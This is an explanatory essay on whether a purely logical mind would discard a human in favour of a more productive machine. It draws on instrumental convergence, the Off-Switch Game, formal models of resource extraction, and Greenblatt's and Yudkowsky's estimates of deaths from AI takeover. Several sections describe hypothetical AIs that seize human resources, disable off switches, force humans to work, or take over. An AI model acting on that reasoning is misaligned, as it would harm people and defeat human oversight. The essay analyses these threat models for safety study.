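# Would a purely logical mind choose a machine over a human that yields fewer resources?

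## The thought experiment and the reasoning behind it

The choice between a human and a more productive machine is a thought experiment about how much a mind would value a person if it had only its goals and reasoning to go on. The mind has settled goals and no feelings. It maintains one human and one machine, which both produce resources it can use, but the machine produces more. It can keep only one. The intended answer is that it keeps the machine. That answer comes with a stronger claim, that only an emotion, such as affection or pity, or a commitment, such as a promise, could have led it to keep the human.

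The chooser is the mind that decides between the human and the machine. It could be a factory owner who cares only about profit, a firm, or an AI system with a production target. Upkeep is the land, energy, food or repairs that keep a human or a machine going. What happens to the one the chooser gives up depends on the details of the story. A dismissed employee may find another job, while a human with no other source of food will die. The argument is the same in both cases, which is a large part of why it is uncomfortable.

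### Goals, means and numbers

A final goal is something the chooser wants for its own sake. Most wants serve some further want. For example, somebody wants a train ticket in order to be in Leeds, and wants to be in Leeds because her sister lives there. The chain of wants eventually ends in a final goal. Instrumental reasoning means working out which available action best serves the final goals one already has. The chooser in the story has fixed goals, meaning that it uses reasoning to select the means and never to revise its final goals.

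Economists turn this into arithmetic with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the chooser prefers. Since actions rarely have certain outcomes, the chooser compares expected utilities: the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, writes this as a sum, which with U for utility comes to

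EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) × U(W)

Here W runs over all the ways the world might turn out, and P_A(W) is the probability of W if the chooser does A. The formula does not require the chooser to feel anything about the numbers.

The standard argument that a logical mind would reason like this is the expected utility theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1940s. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) gives a plain version in *AGI-08 Talk*: an agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles burning fuel. The argument is a little less compelling than it sounds. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) considers a related case, in which a bookmaker exploits someone's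 incoherent probabilities. He observes that an agent who expects to meet no such bookmaker, or who never bets, loses little by being incoherent. So it is natural to assume that the chooser maximises expected utility, but logic does not require every mind to do so.

### The argument in six premises

Suppose the human produces 10 units of resources and uses 4 for upkeep, while the machine produces 100 and uses 20. The net yield is what remains for the chooser after upkeep.

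| | Produces | Upkeep | Net yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The units can be anything the chooser has a use for, such as money or electricity. The reasoning then goes as follows.

1. (Fixed goals) The chooser has final goals, and its reasoning does not revise them.
2. (Best means) The chooser takes whichever available option has the highest expected utility.
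3. (Useful resources) More resources always give the chooser higher expected utility.
4. (Larger yield) The machine's net yield is larger than the human's.
5. (Only one) The chooser must keep either the human or the machine, and cannot keep both.
6. (Nothing else matters) No difference between the two, apart from net yield, affects the chooser's utility.

Therefore the chooser keeps the machine.

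The fourth premise concerns net yield because gross output would mislead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines an action's instrumental value as an improvement in the expected outcome, and requires the comparison to include the resources each choice uses. The machine in the example uses five times as many resources as the human but still has a higher net yield. If its upkeep rose from 20 to 95, it would net only 5, and the chooser would keep the human. The paper also cautions that such a comparison shows which of two alternatives is preferable, but not that either is the best possible choice.

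With these figures, the risk of a breakdown lowers the machine's expected utility but doesn't change the choice. Suppose utility equals the number of units, the human is perfectly reliable, and the machine has a one-in-ten chance of breaking down, in which case it produces nothing and the chooser still loses the 20 units of upkeep. The machine's expected utility is then 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × (−20) = 70, against 6 for the human. The human is the better choice only if the machine works less than 26 per cent of the time. The margin is deliberately wide, because a narrow one would make the puzzle about maintenance.

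### Hume and Weber on what reason can do

The idea that reasoning serves goals and does not set them is roughly David Hume's. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume sets out to prove that reason alone never moves anybody to act and can never oppose a passion in directing the will. He starts with abstract reasoning such as arithmetic. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, and without some such purpose the addition would not move him to do anything. Reasoning about causes and effects does not move people by itself either. If somebody is indifferent to both a cause and its effect, learning that one leads to the other will not make her act. The impulse to act comes from the prospect of pain or pleasure, and reason only directs it. Only a contrary impulse could hold an impulse back, and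 reason cannot produce one. Hume therefore concludes, in his best-known line, that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

On this account, a passion does not represent anything, so it cannot be false or contradict reason. Hume allows only two senses in which a passion is unreasonable: it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or it leads a person to choose means that will not achieve the end. He accepts that a man who would prefer "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger is not going against reason. Neither is someone who prefers 80 units to a person, or the person to the 80 units. In Hume's view, logic gives no grounds for preferring either, though Immanuel Kant later held that reason itself gives grounds to value a person.

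Hume's account also conflicts with the "no feelings" part of the story. A mind with no passions could work out 6 and 80, but the difference would not move it to choose. The chooser has to want something. Hume allows for wants that hardly register as feelings. He calls them calm passions, and he thinks people mistake them for reason because they cause so little disturbance. The chooser must have something like a calm passion, or whatever plays the same role in a machine. "Purely logical" is therefore a slightly misleading description of a mind that chooses the machine because it supplies more of what the mind wants. Hume's examples of calm passions include benevolence and kindness to children, so we can infer very little about what a mind wants from its being unemotional in the ordinary sense.

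In *Economy and Society*, the sociologist Max Weber drew a related distinction between instrumentally rational and value-rational action. In instrumentally rational action, a person uses her expectations about objects and other people as means to ends she has calculated. In value-rational action, she acts because she consciously believes the act is worthwhile in itself, whatever its prospects of success. An owner who keeps an old employee because she believes one does not throw people out is acting value-rationally, and the figures 6 and 80 do not affect her decision. Weber thought that the more absolute such a value becomes, the more irrational the action looks from an instrumental point of view. He also noticed that means can become ends, as when people keep performing a ritual long after they have stopped expecting it to bring rain.

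The thought experiment stipulates that the chooser is Weber's instrumentally rational actor and nothing more, which does not establish anything about rationality in general. Somebody who calls the owner irrational is using only one of Weber's two senses of rationality. The economist Amartya Sen illustrated how odd the instrumental sense is on its own with an "instrumental rationalist" who sees a man cutting off his toes with a blunt knife and advises him to get a sharper one.

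The argument predicts that the chooser would keep the machine, but it doesn't establish that the chooser *ought* to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. His intention to press the button fits his desire and his beliefs. Theories that base what people ought to do on their desires imply that he ought to intend to press it, while theories that base it on what is valuable presumably do not. The thought experiment can avoid this dispute because its prediction depends only on the fit between the chooser's goals and its choice.

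### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's two theses

Hume and Weber explain why reasoning might leave a mind's goals unchanged, but not why a mind with unknown goals should care about resources. The thought experiment draws on more recent writing about artificial intelligence to explain the latter.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include tendencies to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. He reasoned that space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so having more of them would help almost any system achieve its goal.

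Omohundro's favourite illustration is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the robot's utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. It therefore acquires the subgoal of getting more of both, if necessary by breaking into computers and robbing banks. The robot isn't cruel, but its utility function gives no negative weight to murder or any other harm to people. The sixth premise puts the chooser in the same position towards the human.

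The efficiency drive bears on the choice even more directly. Omohundro describes a "resource balance principle": a rational system shifts resources towards the part where a little more would add the most expected utility, until a little more would add the same amount in every part. In the worked example, each unit of upkeep returns 2.5 units through the human and 5 through the machine. Those are averages, and the next unit, which is what matters for the principle, might return less. If the same rates hold for the next unit, the system would move upkeep away from the human. Omohundro did not think designers should accept results like this, and he proposed writing prosocial terms into the utility function to make human welfare one of the final goals.

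Bostrom recast this line of thought as two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be. A brilliant mind might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi. By intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and the thesis is hard to reject if one accepts that definition. Hume's view that beliefs cannot move people to act without desire lends the thesis some support, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if certain beliefs can motivate people on their own, he argues, an agent might have desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or might be highly intelligent and never form them.

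Bostrom also concedes that full rationality may require more than intelligence. Derek Parfit imagined a man who plans his life carefully but doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. That man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and Bostrom's claim is about planning.

According to the orthogonality thesis, a mind choosing between the human and the machine would not come to care about people just by being intelligent, however intelligent it was. The thesis gives no reason to expect indifference either, because a brilliant mind that cares a great deal about the human is as possible as one that cares only about pi.

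The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because they help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom lists acquiring resources among these means, along with self-preservation, better technology, improved cognition and preserving one's present goals. He does not expect agents to stop at a modest amount of resources. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, as long as no other action had higher expected utility. However, an agent without easy ways to acquire resources or turn them into something useful may find that acquiring more is not worth the effort, and rivals complicate matters in ways he says nobody fully understands.

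Bostrom finds the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge. People file their tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to file. Likewise, the chooser doesn't need to be greedy or like machines to prefer the machine. It only needs to recognize that 80 units will do more for its goals than 6.

Both writers think that an agent will usually try to keep its final goals from changing, since a future self with different goals would serve the present ones badly. If they are right, the first premise follows partly from instrumental reasoning. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues instead that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The thought experiment can leave this question open because it stipulates that the goals do not change.

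### Gallow's objection

Gallow tested the convergence thesis using decision theory and found much less support for it than Bostrom had. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are completely unknown. He scores each possible world by how well it satisfies her desires and treats the scores as random draws. Every world has the same expected score, scores above and below the average are equally likely, and knowing one world's score doesn't help predict another's. He then asks which choices such desires would favour.

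In a one-off decision between two options, randomly drawn desires are exactly as likely to make the first option more rational as the second. Gallow finds biases when there are more options or when choices come in sequence. Under slightly stronger assumptions, Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance and towards choices that open up further choices, and in many decisions she leans towards keeping her present desires. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

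Even the biases he does find are weak, in that they make a choice more likely than it would otherwise be but don't guarantee it. He notes that people who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are still very unlikely to say 500,000,000.

If Sia faces the choice once and we know nothing about what she wants, the odds that she keeps the machine are even, even though it yields more resources than the human (80 against 6). This is because the random draw makes her no more likely to prefer a world with more resources than one with fewer. She might want something that only the human's survival would bring about, or she might dislike machines.

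Gallow's second objection, which does not depend on random desires, is that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, if Sia's only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, hoarding resources would only delay the milk.

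The random draw is arguably a peculiar model of any mind that people are likely to build or meet. Gallow grants that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform that task than to have some arbitrary desire, but he sets the point aside. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which also uses decision theory, finds some truth in the convergence claim as it applies to power, but argues that the claim predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The word "serve" raises a further difficulty. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nate Sharadin argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. One candidate is raising the probability that the goal comes about, but Sharadin doubts that the existing accounts support the argument's alarming conclusion.

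None of this changes the choice in the thought experiment, because the story stipulates what Gallow declines to assume. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) takes his lesson to be that arguments about power-seeking need more substantive assumptions about what agents are like and what they want. The thought experiment assumes that more resources raise the chooser's expected utility, which also fixes what "serving" a goal means here, and that nothing else about the two candidates counts. The difference between having resources and pursuing them doesn't affect the choice either, because the machine already exists and its running costs are already deducted from the 80.

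A purely logical mind would choose the machine if it had a use for more resources and cared about nothing else in the choice. This conclusion depends heavily on the second condition, and it is false as a claim about logical minds in general.

### From the premises to the machine

The conclusion follows strictly from the premises. The chooser must keep exactly one of the two options. Only net yield matters to it, so it compares u(6) with u(80). More resources always raise its utility, so u(80) is greater than u(6), however slowly u rises. Its goals are fixed, so u does not change while it deliberates, and it takes the option with the higher utility, which is the one that yields 80.

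Anyone who thinks the chooser would keep the human therefore has to say which premise does not hold for the chooser. If the chooser could keep both, it might let them trade. If the human's welfare were among its final goals, that could outweigh the machine's 74-unit lead.

Emotions and commitments can change the choice only by violating a premise. Affection for the human would be a difference between the human and the machine other than yield, contrary to the sixth premise. A binding promise would make the chooser pass over the higher-yield option, contrary to the second. But the six premises don't support the further claim that only emotions or commitments could change the choice. A chooser with neither could still face a human who knows how to break the machine, and the figure of 80 would then no longer be reliable.

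## How the content of the goals changes the answer

The chooser takes the machine partly because, by the story's premise, the chooser cares only about net yield. Logic does not require that goal. A mind that ranks outcomes by whether a particular person is alive in them can be as consistent as one that ranks them by how much electricity they contain.

### A weight on the human

The simplest goal that mentions the human adds one term to the chooser's utility:

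U = R + wH

Here R is net yield, H is 1 if the chooser keeps the human and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight it places on the human. Keeping the human is worth 6 + w and keeping the machine is worth 80, so the chooser prefers to keep the human only if w exceeds 74. At exactly 74 it has no preference.

The weight, w, is the most net yield the chooser would give up for the human's sake. A chooser with a weight of 50 cares about the human and would refuse a machine that netted 55, but it would accept one that netted 80. An onlooker who sees it accept the second machine can infer that w is at most 74, but not that w is zero.

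The number doesn't have to come from a feeling. A founder can write it into a firm's charter, and a programmer can write it into an objective. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky explains that the chess program Stockfish defends every pawn because it is very good at steering games towards a win, without anything like human passion. A program equally good at steering towards outcomes in which H is 1 would protect the human just as stubbornly, with just as little feeling. Whether reason requires every chooser to have a large w is a separate question.

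A large weight on H helps the human only as far as the definition of H allows. If H is 1 whenever the human is alive on the premises, a chooser with a weight of 100 will spend resources on food and a locked room. It will not spend any more to make the room pleasant, because that would lower R without raising H. Omohundro's proposal to write human welfare into the utility function therefore requires more than a term for survival.

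### Goals that a few units satisfy

The original chooser always has a use for more resources. Suppose instead that its only goal is to run a lighthouse through the winter, which takes 5 units. Its utility is 1 if it gets at least 5 units and 0 if it gets fewer. The human's 6 units and the machine's 80 both give a utility of 1, so the two options tie, and even a weight of 0.001 on the human would make the chooser pick the human.

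With a goal like this, reliability matters far more than yield. In the earlier case, the human is perfectly reliable and the machine has a one-in-ten chance of breaking down. A chooser that always wants more prefers the machine, by 70 to 6. The lighthouse keeper prefers the human, by 1 to 0.9, even though it has no concern for the human. But it would prefer a machine that never fails to a human who has one bad year in ten, because the human's yield is only one unit above what the lighthouse needs.

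A chooser with a modest goal may still find uses for a large surplus. Bostrom's agent, for example, keeps checking that it has made its 32 paperclips. The lighthouse keeper could likewise spend 75 spare units on backup lamps if it wanted to be as certain as possible of meeting its goal. The two options tie only if the extra units don't help it at all, even by raising its confidence.

Yudkowsky doubts that advanced AI systems would have such easily satisfied goals. He says that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also argues that satisficing, which means accepting any plan whose expected utility passes some threshold, is unstable, because building a successor that maximises would pass the threshold too. And a utility function with a hundred pieces can't be fully satisfied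 if even one of them always improves with more energy. A chooser with a hundred goals might find the human and the machine equally good for ninety-nine of them, but would still choose the machine because of the hundredth.

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* is more hopeful. It says that some unintended AI preferences, notably a kind of reward-seeking, will quite plausibly take few resources to satisfy, and suggests that developers consider satisfying them to avoid turning a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. Both this paper and MIRI's essay predict what kinds of systems companies will build. Whichever prediction is right, a goal that 5 units satisfy is coherent, and it gives a logical mind no reason to prefer 80 units to 6.

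### Machines that may not work

Suppose the machine yields 80 units with probability p and otherwise nothing, while the human reliably yields 6. If the chooser's utility equals the number of units, the machine is worth 80p, and it is the better choice when p exceeds 6/80, or 7.5 per cent. Even a machine that fails nine times out of ten meets that threshold. The earlier threshold was 26 per cent because the chooser also lost the 20 units of upkeep on a broken machine.

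That remarkable tolerance for failure depends on what the chooser wants the units for. The table gives the threshold for four goals.

| What the chooser's utility depends on | The machine wins if it works more than |
|---|---|
| Net yield | 7.5% of the time |
| The square root of net yield | 27.4% of the time |
| Net yield, plus 30 for keeping the human | 45% of the time |
| Getting at least 5 units | No threshold: a perfect machine only ties |

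With the square root, each extra unit adds less than the one before, so a small certain yield compares better with a large uncertain one.

A chooser that gives the human a weight of 30 still picks a reliable machine, by 80 to 36, because 30 is well short of the 74 needed to match it. A chooser with no concern for the human picks the machine even if it works only 40 per cent of the time, since the machine is then worth 32 and the human 6. But if the chooser gives the human a weight of 30 and the machine works only 40 per cent of the time, the chooser picks the human, by 36 to 32.

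### A human who knows what the goal requires

A chooser can have a fixed goal and still be unsure what the goal requires. For example, a robot that has to do what is best for its owner may not know what that is. A human who does know is then valuable as a source of information, in addition to the 6 units.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose goal is to maximise a human's utility, but which is uncertain what that utility is. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. If the robot is off, the utility is 0.

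Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which. The options are worth:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human permits the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot keeps all of the possible gain and avoids all of the possible loss. Its advantage over acting at once is 4, which is exactly the loss it avoids (0.4 × 10). For a human who always decides correctly, the general formula for the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

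Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0) }

With the figures above, that is 4, the smaller of 6 and 4. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard theorem in decision theory that the expected value of information is never negative.

The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good. If it is 99 per cent confident, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9. If it is certain, both are worth 10, because the human's answer can no longer change what the robot does and so has no value to it.

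A robot that knows an action is good should act without asking even a slightly unreliable human, because a human who makes the wrong call one time in ten reduces the value of deferring to 9. The uncertain robot should still ask the same human, because deferring is worth 5 to it and acting only 2. For the opposite extreme, the paper gives the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a small child on the way to preschool. The car should not offer this passenger an off switch, because the car knows roughly what it should do and the child would be a poor judge of its driving.

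In the original choice, suppose the chooser also has a project that will gain or lose it 200 units, with the same odds as before, and only the human knows which. The project is worth 120 units if the chooser can ask the human and 40 if it can't. Keeping the human is therefore worth 6 + 120 = 126 units and keeping the machine is worth 80 + 40 = 120, so the chooser keeps the human even though w is zero. At these odds, it does so only if the stakes exceed 185 units. With only 10 units at stake, keeping the machine is worth 82 units and keeping the human 12, so the chooser keeps the machine.

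This reason for keeping the human may not last. Once the human has answered, the chooser is back to comparing 6 with 80, unless it expects more questions that only the human can answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model the human is the robot's only source of information about its objective. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. The human could still have some value after the robot learned the goal, since the human may know facts about the world that the robot doesn't.

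According to the paper, a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants does less good for the human, and the loss grows faster when the robot has many actions to choose from. A designer who keeps a chooser unsure to protect the human could therefore make it less helpful.

This robot also differs from the original chooser in that its goal is to satisfy the human's wants, and most humans want fairly strongly not to be discarded. A chooser whose only goal is to get electricity would consult the human only for information that helps it do so.

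### An agent indifferent to one region of its world

So far the chooser has compared two candidates. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a more general model of an agent that is indifferent to the place where humans live.

Their universe consists of separate regions, each of which is in some state. The agent acts in every region at each step, and its actions can use up resources or produce them. Its utility is a sum over the regions,

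U(s) = Σ U_i(s_i)

where s_i is the final state of region i. The agent picks whichever feasible plan leads to the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if that region adds the same amount whatever state it ends in. Anything the agent does there is purely instrumental.

The central concept is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions within a region that may need some resources to start but causes no permanent loss, and that eventually yields new resources. Building solar panels is an example. If an agent doesn't care what happens in a region containing a cheap lunch, and the new resources would let it do better elsewhere, then every optimal plan extracts resources from that region.

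A further theorem covers an agent that does care about the region. If the gain elsewhere is larger than the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states, every optimal plan still extracts resources. This generalizes the threshold of 74 in the example, where the region's best and worst states differ by w and the gain elsewhere is 74 units.

A toy example, the Bit Universe, shows what extraction can look like. Every region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently ruins the bit, and it can use one unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, but values them more in some regions than in others. If it places no value on a region, and there are enough 0s elsewhere for the energy to be useful, it burns every bit in that region or all but one. If it does value the region, it still turns bits there into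 1s or burns them until at most one 0 remains. Either way, anybody living in the region who liked the original pattern loses it.

The theorems are weaker than the toy example because they show only that the agent will extract some resources, which it could do by buying goods from the inhabitants at a profit. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach their grimmer conclusion by adding that a sufficiently powerful agent would have options that yield more than trade. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly ten times that much energy in biomass, so they find it implausible that stripping the Earth would not yield a net gain.

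The assumptions also favour the agent. It stands outside the world it acts on and in effect knows the result of every plan. The regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources, and any people in them matter only as something whose behaviour it can predict. Under these assumptions, the agent's indifference does not protect people, though the paper acknowledges that the model cannot predict when an agent of limited ability would start behaving this way.

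### How small a concern could be enough

The further theorem is also compatible with a more hopeful argument. If the gain from exploiting the human region is tiny, a tiny concern for that region should outweigh the gain. Ryan Greenblatt develops this argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which is about how many people would die if AI systems with goals their developers didn't intend seized effectively all power.

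Greenblatt agrees that if those systems had no motive to keep humans alive, everybody would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he thinks sparing people would delay the expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. For an AI that could eventually use the resources of much of the universe, he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the total. In the original example, keeping the human gives up 74 of 80 units, or 92.5 per cent. If the loss were instead a billionth of the 80 units, or 0.00000008, the chooser would need to give the human a weight only slightly larger than that to keep them.

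He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that AI systems would have at least a small motivation of this sort, either because they cared slightly themselves or because other powerful beings would reward them for sparing humans. But he lists several ways it could fail to help. An impatient AI might see even a month's delay as a serious loss, and rival AIs in an industrial race might be unable to wait. An AI might also never get round to such a minor priority, just as human organisations seldom get round to theirs. A small motivation would do little for people who were in the way during the takeover itself. He estimates a 25 per cent chance of human extinction given a takeover, and an expected death toll of about half of all people. All these percentages are guesses, and he calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin thinks relatively few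 deaths or outright extinction would be more likely than something in between, partly because people would fight back.

Yudkowsky argues in his essay that people won't be safe just because sparing them would take few resources. The Earth intercepts about 0.00000005 per cent of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to everybody who would like it. He can afford to, so whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. In the formula, when w is zero, giving up any resources at all is too much. Greenblatt accepts this, so he and Yudkowsky differ mainly on how likely w is to be above zero.

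In a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano argues that an AI would probably care enough about humans to give up a tiny share of its resources for them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He knows of no convincing account of AI psychology that rules out a similarly slight concern for humans. Soares replies that he finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but that it might then replace humans with an optimised imitation. The Bit Universe agent does much the same to a region it values. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that acting nicely 95 per cent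 of the time does not make an AI 95 per cent nice.

I think the most serious difficulty for Greenblatt lies in what "a little" means.

A reader's reply to the Redwood Research notes imagines an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 from each star it uses for itself. Eight billion lives are then worth 8 million stars to it, far more than the solar system. But if a billionth of everything it could reach came to a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, that galaxy would be worth more than ten thousand times as much to it as the lives. A chooser with a fixed w compares amounts rather than shares, so even a billionth of the total can outweigh the humans.

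Shares matter to a chooser with a different kind of utility function, such as

U = R × (1 + sH)

Suppose keeping the human raises the value of everything else by a proportion s. If sparing people takes a billionth of the total resources, an s just above a billionth is enough to justify it, however large the total is. Some people's generosity works roughly like this, as when they give away a fixed percentage of their income. Greenblatt's argument needs AI systems to care in roughly this way or to have a very large fixed weight, and he says the result depends on their exact preferences. The reader put the chance that training would produce even the fixed kind of concern at only about 1 per cent.

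Neither kind of slight concern is enough to save the human in the original example. A fixed weight would have to exceed 74, and s would have to exceed 12.3, which would make everything else the chooser has more than thirteen times as valuable with the human there. These thresholds are so high because saving the human means giving up the whole machine.

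## Choosing one or keeping both

Saving the human means giving up so many resources because, under the fifth premise, the chooser can keep only the human or the machine. If it could keep both, it would net 86 units instead of 80, and it would prefer that even if it had no concern for the human.

Sometimes the chooser really can keep only one, as when a firm has a single vacancy. But in many versions of the story, nothing obvious stops it from keeping the machine and also employing the human. Whether it would do so depends on what else it could do with the 4 units that go to the human's upkeep. If the machine could use those units at its usual rate of return, which is twice the human's, the chooser would stop feeding the human even though it could keep both, in line with Omohundro's resource balance principle. If the machine is already running at full capacity and the chooser can't build another,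 the units have no better use, so it would keep the human.

The chooser may have to pick only one because that is a rule of the story, or because the human and the machine need the same resources. People who expect the chooser to keep both usually appeal to comparative advantage.

### Trading with a slower partner

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative it gives up. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it can make it at a lower opportunity cost than another producer, even if it is slower at making everything. The economist David Ricardo used the idea in the early nineteenth century to explain trade between countries.

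Suppose the chooser owns a machine that can make chips or do repairs, and a human nearby can do the same jobs much more slowly.

| | Chips in an hour | Repairs in an hour | Chips given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Human | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The machine is a hundred times faster at chips and twenty-five times faster at repairs. But the human has the comparative advantage in repairs, because the machine could have made 2 chips in the time it takes to do one repair, while the human could have made only half a chip.

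Suppose the chooser needs repairs done and pays the human one chip for each. In an hour, the human does two repairs and earns 2 chips, twice what the human could have made alone. The machine would have needed 0.04 hours for the same repairs, and it can make 4 chips in that time. By paying the human 2 chips, the chooser frees the machine to make those 4, so it gains 2 chips for each hour the human works. Any price between half a chip and 2 chips per repair leaves both better off.

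This gain doesn't depend on how slow the human is. If the machine became ten times faster at both jobs, it would still give up 2 chips for each repair, and an hour of the human's work would still save the chooser 2 chips. But the gain would vanish if the machine improved only at repairs and could do 200 in an hour, because it would then give up half a chip per repair, the same as the human. The gain would also vanish if the machine had idle hours, or if explaining the jobs and checking the results took more than 72 seconds of machine time for each hour of human work.

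Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* applies this reasoning to AI systems, which are limited by computing power as human workers are limited by time. Even if an AI is better than people at every task, the computing power it uses on one task is unavailable for others, so it could gain by leaving some tasks to people.

Yudkowsky thinks trade offers people no protection from advanced AI, but he accepts Ricardo's arithmetic. In the MIRI essay on sunlight, he describes two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the more productive country needs 26 hours of labour and the other needs 50. With trade, they need 25 and 45. He objects that the calculation assumes both countries will go on existing. Ricardo compares trading with leaving each other alone, but a powerful chooser may also be able to eliminate the other party.

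### What the human's upkeep could do instead

The human needs land, food and energy, which the chooser might use for something else. Suppose the resources that keep the human going for an hour could run the machine for 0.1 hours. The chooser would get 10 more chips by taking them, but only 2 by leaving them with the human and trading. Both options would yield the same number of chips if the human's hourly upkeep could run the machine for only 0.02 hours, or 72 seconds, not counting any resources the chooser uses up in taking it.

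More generally, a chooser with no concern for the human does better by trading when

g + c > y × h

Here g is the chooser's gain from an hour of trade, and c is its loss from taking the resources, spread over the hours it expects to use them. The machine's hourly output is y, and h is the number of machine-hours that the human's upkeep would provide. In the example, 2 + c has to exceed 10, so the human is safe only if c is more than 8 chips an hour. If the chooser cares about the human, the value it places on the human also goes on the left-hand side.

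Making the machine ten times faster raises y × h from 10 to 100 but leaves g at 2 chips. In this example, better machines greatly increase the value of the human's land but don't reduce the value of the human's labour to the chooser.

Stuart Armstrong makes this argument in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*. He imagines a human who uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, and an AI that needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The human makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers. The human gets two hamburgers for the energy of one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the human spent on one.

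Armstrong adds that if the human could make 100 videos a day and the universe lasted only one day, the AI would try to seize the energy even with a one-in-fifty-thousand chance of success. That figure holds only if the AI loses nothing when an attempt fails. If failure also ended the trade, the AI would lose a saving of 1,000 joules a day, enough for 50 videos, and would need a chance of about one in a thousand, which is still alarmingly low. Armstrong still thinks comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade if other safeguards already prevent it from taking the human's resources.

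### Labour without the person

The chooser may also be able to force the human to work without pay, which would save it the full 4 chips of machine time instead of 2. Ignoring the resources needed for guards, this is better for the chooser than trading, whatever the upkeep, and better than discarding the human as long as the upkeep would run the machine for less than 0.04 hours. Being useful to the chooser might therefore keep the human alive, but it would not protect them from forced labor.

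*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with chickens. Hens are still the most efficient way to get eggs, so people keep plenty of them, but factory farms keep them in miserable conditions because that is the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Farmers have also replaced the chickens of a thousand years ago with breeds that lay faster. Cattle may eventually lose even the protection of being needed, since several startups are trying to make beef without cows.

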